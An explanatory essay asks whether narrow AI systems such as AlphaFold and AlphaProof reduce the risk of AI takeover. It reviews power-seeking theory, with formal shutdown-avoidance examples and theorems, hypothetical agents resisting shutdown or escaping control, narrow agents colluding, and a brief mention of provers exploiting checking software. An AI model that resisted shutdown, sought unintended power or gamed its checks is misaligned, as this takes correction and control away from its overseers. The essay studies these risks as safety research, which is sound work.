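# Narrow AI Systems Such as AlphaFold and AlphaProof, and Whether Narrow Scope Limits the Risk of AI Takeover

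## Narrow systems, AI takeover and the claim that connects them

A narrow AI system's knowledge and outputs stay within a single domain. Two examples from Google DeepMind are AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and AlphaProof, which searches for mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write their arguments as code so that a small trusted program can check every step. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from broad data and can do many unrelated tasks, from translating a letter to writing software.

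Some researchers think this difference matters a great deal for the risk of an AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems gain control over the world that humans cannot take back. They claim that a system confined to proteins or proofs is much less likely to cause a takeover than a general one, even if it far outperforms every human in its domain. The reason this claim holds, if it does, determines how much a developer could change such a system before the claim stopped being true.

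### Why anyone expects an AI system to seek power

Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch coffee. If the robot chooses its actions by working out which ones end with coffee, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't deliver coffee once it is off. It has this reason even though it doesn't fear death and nobody gave it the goal of surviving. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot would also have a reason to acquire money or a second robot, since either would help it get the coffee.

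The example would work with many goals other than fetching coffee. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists several such means, drawn from earlier writers: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. The thesis predicts power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, options or freedom from shutdown that the designers did not intend.

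Plenty of harmful AI behaviour is not power-seeking. Carlsmith's example is a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may get hurt, but the system does not resist when engineers come to fix it, so the harm is limited to what its existing control of the grid allows. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to plan its electricity deliveries better, or fought attempts to take it off the grid.

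Instrumental convergence also has conditions, which not every narrow system meets. Carlsmith applies it to systems that plan and act using a model of the world, and whose model is good enough to represent what they would gain from power over people and things. He calls the second condition strategic awareness. A system that meets it could predict, roughly as accurately as a person, what would happen if it kept its operators from switching it off, and would use that prediction in its planning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, meets the first condition but not the second. It plans extremely well, but its model covers only the Go board, so it can't represent an off switch, which the coffee robot has to know about to resist being switched off.

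Carlsmith calls the thesis an empirical claim. He allows that training might produce planners that never consider power-seeking plans, and he lists this step among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. This uncertainty gives some hope that general agents won't seek power, but it is also a reason not to treat the conditions as too precise when they seem to show that a narrow system is safe.

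### Three ingredients of a dangerous system

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides up the problem in a closely related way. It describes agency as resting on three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

A system's affordances are the actions it can take. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can think but cannot move, has essentially none, however clever they are. A chess robot can move pieces on a board, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A system cut off from the network still has affordances if it talks to its operators, because it can affect the world through them.

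Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects outputs because of the results they bring about. Bengio and colleagues define it as a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing, but an image classifier that learns only to give each label its correct probability is not. If the classifier's designers artificially count one label double, such as tumours over healthy tissue, it does have a preference under this definition. Plenty of ordinary software also meets the definition, so finding that a system is goal-directed is not yet much cause for alarm.

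Intelligence, as they use the word, covers knowledge and the ability to learn and to reason from what one knows. Breadth is the important part for a takeover. AlphaFold has learned an enormous amount about proteins, but it lacks off-domain knowledge, which is knowledge of things outside its task, such as people, computers and its own training.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three ingredients to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues are more careful in *The Scientist AI*, a newer overview from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded. They write only that removing one ingredient "substantially reduces" the associated risks, and they present this as a starting point rather than a result. This weaker claim is easier to defend because all three ingredients come in degrees,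 and designers usually reduce one without removing it. A system that knows a little about computers has a little of the third ingredient, and nobody has shown how much of it is enough to make a system dangerous.

### The claim about narrow systems

Bengio and colleagues write that narrow AI systems are "unlikely to have the kind of general knowledge" needed to escape human control. Their examples are systems that already do significantly better than humans at predicting protein structures, playing chess and detecting cancer in medical images. Such specialized systems can also outperform powerful generalist ones at the task they were built for.

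This claim depends on what the systems represent about the world, whatever their objectives. It therefore covers chess programs, even though they are designed solely to win. To escape, a chess program would need to represent the fact that it runs on a computer, that somebody owns the computer, and that the owner can be deceived or the computer broken into. Bengio and colleagues present the claim as a judgement about existing systems and offer no experiment to support it. For chess and protein structures, it is hard to see what would overturn it, because the data contain so little information about the rest of the world.

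They later make a stronger claim. A developer could use a safe general system to generate training data in one domain, then train a narrow system on that data. If the developer picks a domain that gives the narrow system no expertise in areas like persuasion or hacking, there can be "strong assurances" that it cannot escape human control by itself, even if it is superhuman at its task.

The condition about the domain matters a lot, and Carlsmith makes the same point. An AI system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, manipulation, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. Yet a system that specializes in breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one that specializes in biology might design a new virus, though both are narrow in the ordinary sense. Narrow scope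 therefore protects people only when it leaves out particular kinds of knowledge and skill. Proteins and proofs are interesting cases because systems limited to them seem to leave out so much.

The words "by itself" matter just as much, because Bengio and colleagues worry that narrow agents with a drive to preserve themselves might collude, each supplying a skill the others lack, or that one of them might find a way to build a more capable successor. They conclude that the safest form of AI has no agency. Narrow systems that do act as agents still carry some risk, in their view, but it may be small enough for people to operate them safely, particularly if their actions are also restricted to the specialised domain.

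### Earlier proposals for limited AI

Researchers looked for safe ways to limit powerful AI systems long before AlphaFold, and they mostly proposed limiting something other than what the systems know.

The oldest of these ideas still discussed is the oracle, a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Limiting a system to answering questions restricts the form of its output, but not what readers do with an answer or what goal the system was pursuing when it gave it.

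In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed restricting agency instead. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* presents the difference between an agent and a tool as two small programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. Karnofsky insisted that a tool differed from an oracle, because the oracles in the literature were agents with wants of their own that humans had to confine, whereas a tool had no wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute was not persuaded that the category was new, and his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* classes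 the proposal among "non-self-modifying planning Oracles".

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) restricts the task each system performs. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job, with agents as one class of product among many. However, a system with a bounded job can still have broad knowledge. Drexler's example is machine translation, where developers train on open-ended text and knowing more about the world improves translations. Because a translation system may need very broad knowledge to do its one task well, it is not a narrow system by the definition at the start of this section.

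The most recent proposal is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2025 and LawZero is now building. It restricts the system's motives by training it to estimate the probability of statements without feedback on the effects of its estimates. The system's actions are also limited, but its understanding is meant to be as deep and broad as possible.

None of the four designs depends on the system being ignorant of the wider world. Oracles, tools and Scientist AI are meant to be useful because they know a great deal about it. Relying on AlphaFold's narrowness is different because it assumes the system lacks that knowledge, so objections to oracles or tools do not automatically apply.

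### Narrow is not the same as non-agentic

A narrow system can therefore be agentic, and a broad one can be non-agentic. In the table, "predictor" means a system trained only to match its output to a target, with no reward for what the output later causes.

| | Predictor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AlphaFold | AlphaProof, inside its domain |
| General | Scientist AI (under construction) | A general-purpose model that plans and acts with tools |

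AlphaFold learns to match known protein structures. AlphaProof, by contrast, counts as a narrow agent by the standard that Bengio and colleagues apply to chess, because DeepMind trained it with rewards for reaching proofs that Lean accepts. The goals it was designed to have lie entirely within Lean. Narrow agents can still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also include self-driving cars in this category, and a car acts in the physical world and can kill a pedestrian, though it is very hard to see how it could take over a government.

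The positions in the table also show how many safeguards each system has. AlphaFold is short of all three ingredients, since it has no evident goal in the world, knows about little besides proteins, and can only output a structure. AlphaProof does have a goal, so its safety depends more on its limited knowledge and limited ability to act. Scientist AI is deliberately given broad knowledge. Its designers limit both its goals and its ability to act, arguing that safety needs redundancy because agency is a matter of degree. The general agent has all three ingredients to some extent, and companies are working to increase each of them. Reassurance about AlphaFold therefore does not simply transfer to AlphaProof, even though people tend to mention the two together.

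That leaves two questions. One is whether a narrow system would seek power, which depends on its goals, knowledge and reach, and on whether these change when somebody trains it further or connects it to something else. The other is whether building such systems lowers the total risk of takeover in a world that also builds general ones. A system that would not seek power does not necessarily lower that risk, because a harmless protein predictor does not stop another company from building a general agent. Bengio and colleagues hope that countries would find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems already delivered many of the benefits. Carlsmith sees pressure toward general systems, because many of the jobs that people want AI to do seem to require planning with a broad understanding of the world, and leaving those jobs undone would be a large loss.

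## What AlphaFold and AlphaProof are trained to do, and where they touch the outside world

The published designs of AlphaFold and AlphaProof are good evidence about each system's goals, knowledge and reach. AlphaFold is about as narrow as people suppose, but AlphaProof is broader than its reputation suggests, mainly because of the data its network was trained on and the language it writes in.

### From a sequence to a shape

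A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can write the chain as a string of letters, one per amino acid, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. After decades of effort, experimental structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

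*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold 2, the second version of the system, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Before the neural network runs, ordinary software searches databases for related sequences, such as the same protein in other species, and lines them up so that matching positions share a column. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a mutation in one often has to make up for a mutation in the other. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, a review for structural biologists, describes how such alignments reveal which amino acids evolve together. Two columns that vary together therefore suggest that the two positions are close in space.

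The first part of the network, the Evoformer, processes the alignment and a table with one entry for every pair of positions, passing information back and forth between them. A second part, the structure module, turns the result into a shape by moving and rotating each amino acid into place. The network then refines its output by feeding it back in as input, in three cycles according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The final output is the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen.

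Each predicted structure comes with confidence scores. One score, from 0 to 100, estimates how closely the structure around each amino acid will match an experiment. Another estimates, for each pair of amino acids, how far out of place one will be when the predicted and real structures are lined up on the other. These scores matter because accuracy varies a lot along the chain. When Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues ran AlphaFold on nearly every human protein, it gave confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids.

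AlphaFold 2 became known through its results at CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures they have not seen. In the 2020 round it scored 244.0 on the organisers' main measure, and the runner-up scored 92.1.

### What AlphaFold's training measures

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. They also used a trained version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the archive's structures.

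The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is a weighted sum:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{FAPE}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{aux}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{dist}} + 2.0\,L_{\text{msa}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{conf}}$$

The first term measures how far the predicted atoms are from the true ones. Since a protein has no natural "up", the formula compares the two structures from the point of view of each amino acid in turn:

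$$L_{\text{FAPE}} = \frac{1}{Z}\;\underset{i,j}{\text{mean}}\;\min\!\left(d_{\max},\;\left\lVert T_i^{-1}x_j-\hat T_i^{-1}\hat x_j\right\rVert\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the position of atom $j$, $T_i$ is the position and orientation of amino acid $i$, and hats mark the true structure. $T_i^{-1}x_j$ is the position of atom $j$ as seen from amino acid $i$. The cap $d_{\max}$, usually 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre), stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. $Z$ only sets the scale.

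The other loss terms score smaller tasks of the same kind. $L_{\text{aux}}$ scores the structure module's intermediate shapes, and $L_{\text{dist}}$ scores predicted distances between pairs of amino acids. $L_{\text{msa}}$ scores how well the network fills in hidden parts of the alignment, and $L_{\text{conf}}$ compares the network's confidence with its actual error. In the last phase of training, Jumper and colleagues added penalties for physically impossible bonds and overlapping atoms.

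Each of these loss terms compares an output with a stored answer or a fixed rule of chemistry. The loss does not depend on whether a biologist uses the predicted structure. AlphaFold is therefore strictly a predictor, and its objective does not reward it for influencing anybody. Retraining it on some of its own predictions complicates this slightly, but nobody scored those predictions by their effects on the world. Its confidence scores are the closest it comes to representing itself, but they only estimate the error in its predictions about a protein, which is far from knowing that it is a program somebody could switch off.

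AlphaFold 3 covers more of chemistry. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, extended the system from proteins to complexes that also contain DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules, which include most drugs. They swapped the Evoformer for a simpler module called the Pairformer, a change that the review *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* also describes, and they replaced the structure module with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, software adds random noise to the true positions of the atoms and the network learns to recover them. In symbols, the main term of the loss is roughly

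$$\left\lVert D(x+\sigma\varepsilon,\sigma)-x\right\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the true structure, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is the amount of it and $D$ is the network's guess. To make a prediction, the network starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the noise in steps.

Diffusion models can produce neat structures for parts of a molecule that are actually floppy. Abramson and colleagues countered this by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which shows floppy regions as loose ribbons, to the training data. The new version is more useful to chemists, including those with bad intentions, but it has no more information about computers or people than the earlier one, and it is still trained only to match a target.

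### How Lean checks a proof

AlphaProof's search produces candidate proofs, and Lean checks them. In Lean, the statement of a theorem is a type, the programming term for a kind of data such as "whole number" or "piece of text", and a proof is a value of that type. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), an open rebuild of AlphaProof's method that uses much less computing power, gives a small example. Proving that a − b = a whenever b = 0 requires constructing a value whose type is the statement "a − b = a". Lean checks the proof by checking the value's type, much as ordinary programming software checks types and reports an error when a program tries to add a number to a name.

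Few people write these objects out by hand. Most give Lean commands called tactics, each of which fills a hole, or goal, in the unfinished object and may leave smaller ones. A proof by induction, for instance, replaces one goal with two, the starting case and the step from each number to the next. Once no goals remain, Lean's kernel, a small trusted checker, tests the finished object against the basic axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

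The kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the program that found it, which is a large part of AlphaProof's appeal for safety. But the kernel cannot check whether the Lean statement matches the question a mathematician had in mind. It also helps only if the surrounding software sends the whole proof through it, and provers have occasionally exploited software that did not.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaProof

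*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as an agent inspired by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof's main component is a language model that takes the current state of a proof as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. The paper's supplement lists 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) gives 30 billion, which looks like an error.

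Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code and mathematical writing, according to their supplement. They then trained it to imitate people, using 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a human chose next. The pairs came from Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

People have written so little mathematics in Lean that imitation alone would have given AlphaProof too little practice. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Thomas Hubert, the paper's first author, described this step to reporters in 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz*, 2024). The model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations must have been wrong, but this does little harm in training because,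 as Chen and Jiang point out, a wrong translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

AlphaProof then practised on these statements by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a higher score. A component called the matchmaker chooses the problems and how much computing power each receives, so AlphaProof controls neither. In half of the attempts, the task is to disprove the statement instead of proving it. The matchmaker favours statements that AlphaProof proves only some of the time, and gives a thousandth of the weight to one that AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row. A new problem gets a search budget of 250 simulations, which the matchmaker raises by 17% after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000.

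The search builds a tree of possible proofs. At a given state the network suggests six tactics, Lean runs them, and those that work lead to new states. To decide where to look next, the search follows the branch with the highest value of a formula of roughly this form:

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of using tactic $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network assigns to that tactic. $N(s)$ counts visits to the state, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the tactic there, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search favors tactics with good results, as well as tactics with a high $\pi(a\mid s)$ that it has rarely tried.

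Each tactic costs one point, so a shorter proof earns a higher score. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the longest part counts. If $G(s)$ is the total score still to come from state $s$, and the tactic leads to separate goals $s_1,\dots,s_n$, then

$$G(s)=-1+\min_i G(s_i)$$

with $G=0$ for a goal that is finished. Since the scores are negative, the minimum picks out the longest branch. The search also works on the part that looks hardest first, because the proof fails if any part does.

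### One proof through the loop

The supplement prints a two-step proof of a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students. Four numbers satisfy a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and add up to 1, and the task is to prove that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1.$$

Suppose that this problem came up in training. The opening state is a piece of text that lists the assumptions and the single goal. Among the tactics that the network suggests is one that brings in a library theorem, the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Applied to these four numbers, with the same numbers as weights, it yields

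$$a^a b^b c^c d^d \le a^2+b^2+c^2+d^2.$$

Lean accepts the tactic and returns a new state. The goal hasn't changed, but the theorem now appears among the assumptions, with three of its conditions still to fill in.

In the new state, the network suggests a tactic called nlinarith, which tries to derive an inequality by multiplying and adding ones already known. The network also supplies the three missing conditions (c and d are not negative, and the numbers sum to 1) and four facts about cubes, such as the expansion of (a − b)³. The cubes are a good hint because a person would probably prove the remaining inequality, (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1, by comparing the left side with (a + b + c + d)³, which equals 1. nlinarith proves the inequality, and the kernel can check the complete proof.

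The proof used two tactics, so it scores −2 from the opening state and −1 from the middle one. Both state-tactic pairs go into a store that holds up to 60 million. The store supplies most of the examples for the next round of training, and about a tenth come from human proofs. Training makes each successful tactic more likely in the state where it worked, and moves the network's estimates for the two states toward −2 and −1.

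Lean's own automation did much of the proving in this example, and the score counts each call to it as a single step, however much computing it takes. AlphaProof therefore learns to leave work to powerful tactics when it can. It is trained to find a short list of commands that makes Lean report no remaining goals, which in this example is the same as finding a correct proof.

### Extra training on one hard problem

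For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues continue training AlphaProof after it has seen the problem, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes a large set of variants: simpler cases, generalisations and close relatives. AlphaProof then runs the same loop on the variants and the original together, and its network adapts to that one problem.

The extra training helps a lot but takes a great deal of computing. On past IMO problems in number theory, AlphaProof solved 38.6% with two minutes on one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and 61.3% with twelve hours. With the extra training, it solved 70.3% at 50 chip-days per problem and 75.7% at 500. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, the same increases in computing raised its score only from 11.2% to 20.3%.

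DeepMind used this method at the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest, which only five human contestants solved. It failed to solve the other two, both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a combined score of 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. No AI system had reached medal standard before, but others have since far exceeded it.

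AlphaProof had help from people and from a general-purpose model. Mathematicians translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. All three of the problems that AlphaProof solved also asked contestants to find an answer before proving it, for example by listing every pair of numbers with some property. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, AlphaProof determined the answers itself. According to a passage from the later paper, quoted by a reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread that Eric Wieser started in 2025, the team generated hundreds of candidate answers with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python code, and the right answers were among them. AlphaProof produced the proofs, which were the hard part.

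### An audit of the two designs

| | AlphaFold | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Experimental structures, related sequences, and its own confident predictions | Code and mathematical text, human Lean proofs, about 80 million machine-translated statements, and its own successful proofs |
| Objective | Match the known structure and estimate its own error | Reach a proof that Lean accepts in as few steps as possible |
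| Permitted outputs | Atomic coordinates and confidence scores | Tactics, written as text, which Lean runs immediately |
| Source of feedback | Stored structures and fixed chemical rules | Lean's response to each tactic |
| What deployment adds | A public database and a prediction server, both for human users | Hand translation and guessed answers in 2024; later, general-purpose agents that call it |

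With respect to takeover, AlphaFold looks harmless in every row. AlphaProof's entries for objective and feedback are also reassuring, but for a different reason. Although AlphaProof is an agent, its reward depends only on what happens inside Lean, so a proof's score is unaffected by whether anyone reads it or likes it.

The training data are harder to judge. AlphaGo could not represent an off switch because it was trained only on Go. AlphaProof, however, was trained on more than mathematics. Its network began with 300 billion tokens of text, much of it code, which is full of references to files, networks, passwords and the people who maintain them. Little in its later training required this knowledge, and that training may have erased some of it.

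DeepMind has not released enough for outsiders to find out how much AlphaProof retained from the text it was trained on. Kripner and Straka note that both its code and its data are closed. The supplement gives the size of the text collection but doesn't list the documents, and testing the network directly for knowledge of computers or people would require access to it. AlphaFold 2 is much easier to inspect, since its code and trained network are public.

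Kripner and Straka's rebuild suggests that the method may work with less training text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter network from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical and code-related text, fine-tuned it on Lean proofs, and ran a similar loop of search and reinforcement learning. It solved 50.8% of the problems in MiniF2F, a standard test set, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. But their text also came from the web, and their system is far weaker than AlphaProof, so the experiment doesn't show whether a prover can reach the top level without training on broad text. A developer concerned about off-domain knowledge could test this fairly cheaply by filtering the text and measuring how much the prover's performance drops.

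Gemini, a general model, prepared AlphaProof's practice problems by translating them into formal statements. Kripner and Straka add up the reported computing and find that this translation took 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. AlphaProof received only the formal statements, which could teach it little about the outside world. Gemini's role is therefore weak evidence about whether AlphaProof itself would seek power. It matters more for the idea that narrow systems could replace general ones, because somebody had to build a general system to make this narrow one so good.

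AlphaProof's permitted outputs deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because it writes text in a full programming language, while a chess program can only name a legal move. Lean's proof tools are Lean programs, and users can change the language's syntax and meaning, as Kripner and Straka do in their own tools. Lean code can also read files and start other programs, even from inside a proof, unless the surrounding software blocks it. What AlphaProof can reach therefore depends on how DeepMind set up Lean and the machines it runs on, and those details are in code that DeepMind has not released. The six proofs in the supplement contain only mathematics, and the reward gives AlphaProof no obvious reason to try anything else, but its limits still depend on computer security rather than on the rules of a game.

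The two systems also differ in how they are deployed. AlphaFold's outputs go to people. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* reports that the public database holds over 214 million predicted structures, and that the free AlphaFold 3 server allowed each user 30 predictions a day at the time of the study. A biologist may use a predicted structure for something important, but AlphaFold takes no part in that decision.

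Other AI systems now use AlphaProof too. In AlphaProof Nexus, a newer DeepMind project, agents built on Gemini write proofs in Lean and can call AlphaProof to fill in missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. AlphaProof's task hasn't changed, but a general-purpose model now selects the problems it works on and determines how the results are used.

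## Power-seeking theory applied to a closed domain

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent whose only task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the agent turned the planet and everyone on it into computers. DeepMind trained AlphaProof, which is also an agent, to do a very similar job. The mathematics of power-seeking helps explain why AlphaProof is less worrying than Minsky's agent, and what could make it more like that agent.

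*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Minsky's story and develops a formal theory of when seeking power is the best way to reach a goal. Its aim was to settle whether the worry has a mathematical basis or comes from people imagining machines with human drives.

### A measure of power

Their theory uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. A Markov decision process has five parts:

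- a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in
- a finite set of actions
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$
- a reward function $R$, which assigns a number $R(s)$ to each state
- a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. The optimal value of a state is the largest total reward that any policy can expect from there:

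$$V^*_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, starting from $s_0=s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events.

Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They treat each reward function as a possible goal and average the optimal value over many of them:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

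$\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $R\sim\mathcal D$ means $R$ is a random draw from it. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### The shutdown example

Suppose an agent has two moves. "Off" leads to a final state that it can never leave. "Stay on" leads to a hallway with three doors, each leading to a different final state. Every state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent optimizes only for long-run reward, so only its final state matters.

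Once the agent is off, it gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the hallway it can pick the largest of three such rewards, which averages 3/4. These averages are the POWER of the two states.

Staying on is optimal whenever at least one of the three doors beats "off". There are four final states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" is best for a quarter of reward functions and staying on is best for the other 3/4. With $n$ doors the share is

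$$1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 99% for 99 doors. Nothing in the example marks "off" as bad. Staying on usually wins because more of the possible outcomes lie that way.

A counting argument gives a similar result without assuming that rewards are drawn independently. For any reward function that makes "off" the best state, say with 10 for "off" and 6, 3 and 0 for the doors, swapping the 10 with each door's reward in turn produces three new reward functions that favour staying on. Different starting functions never produce the same new one, so for each reward function that favours "off", at least three rearranged ones favour staying on. Turner and colleagues mean a count of this kind when they write that something holds for "most" reward functions.

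They prove that the pattern is general. If the options at one state include a relabelled copy of the options at another, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward. Moving toward the larger set is also optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent can't reach either set by another route. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any given state where they could stay forever. Researchers usually model shutdown as a state of this kind that the agent cannot leave, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

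The theorems don't imply that an action leading to more POWER is always more likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, the two available moves lead to states with POWER 3/4 and 2/3, but the move to the lower-POWER state is optimal twice as often because the other move is a detour for most goals. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that trained systems rarely do, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

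### From optimal agents to trained ones

Two later papers address the gap between optimal agents and trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker property called retargetability. A system is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ rearranged versions that lead elsewhere, and all of these versions are distinct, then at least $n$ times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it.

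The paper's example is a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means being killed by a ghost and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. An agent that maximises a utility function survives under most utility functions. A program that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three. The theorem covers both, so a "tendency to seek power" in this sense doesn't require the system to care about anything. A program that always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

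Retargetability depends on which outcomes a system can pursue. A user can have AlphaProof try to prove almost any formal statement or its negation, but anyone who wanted it to try to stay switched on would first have to change its inputs and outputs.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address another gap by accounting for how training shapes an agent's goals. They consider every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

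Suppose an agent faces a choice about shutdown that never came up in training. Training left open how much the agent values the new states, so swapping their rewards would not change how it behaved in training. Krakovna and Kramar apply the counting argument to these swaps and find that, if the agent cares enough about the future, $n/(n+1)$ of the goals compatible with training lead it to avoid shutdown, where $n$ is the number of new states it can reach and keep returning to. They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks one at random from the compatible set, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training.

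The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the goal is picked at random. The CoinRun agent learned an unintended goal, but it was a simple shortcut that worked every time in training, which isn't much like a random draw.

### A game made only of proof positions

A Markov decision process can model a prover's task. Each state is a proof position, each action is a tactic, and Lean determines the next state. The process ends when no goals remain.

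The theorems apply inside this game. Under most reward functions, a good policy keeps options open, and real provers and game programs behave similarly. A prover may keep an assumption it could need later, and a chess engine tends to keep its pieces mobile. These are power-seeking actions in the formal sense, but the options they preserve are all proof positions or chess positions.

AlphaProof's actual reward subtracts a point for each tactic, so the best policy ends the game as quickly as possible. This reward also violates Krakovna and Kramar's assumption about negative rewards. In their proof, the agent avoids shutdown because it can collect a reward elsewhere repeatedly, but an agent gains nothing by returning to a state where it loses a point on every visit.

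No tactic in the game represents switching the computer off or keeping it on, so the theorems make no prediction about shutdown. That is far from a proof that AlphaProof would accept being shut down. A Markov decision process is a description that somebody chose, and the computer running AlphaProof has an off switch whether or not the description includes one. This description is reassuring only if what AlphaProof has learned and can do stays within what the description covers.

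### Four conditions

A system could depart from that description through its goals, its knowledge or its actions. Ruling these out gives four conditions for a narrow system:

- Its objective refers only to objects in the domain.
- Its learned model does not represent the world outside the domain.
- None of its permitted outputs changes anything outside the domain.
- It cannot obtain computing time by acting.

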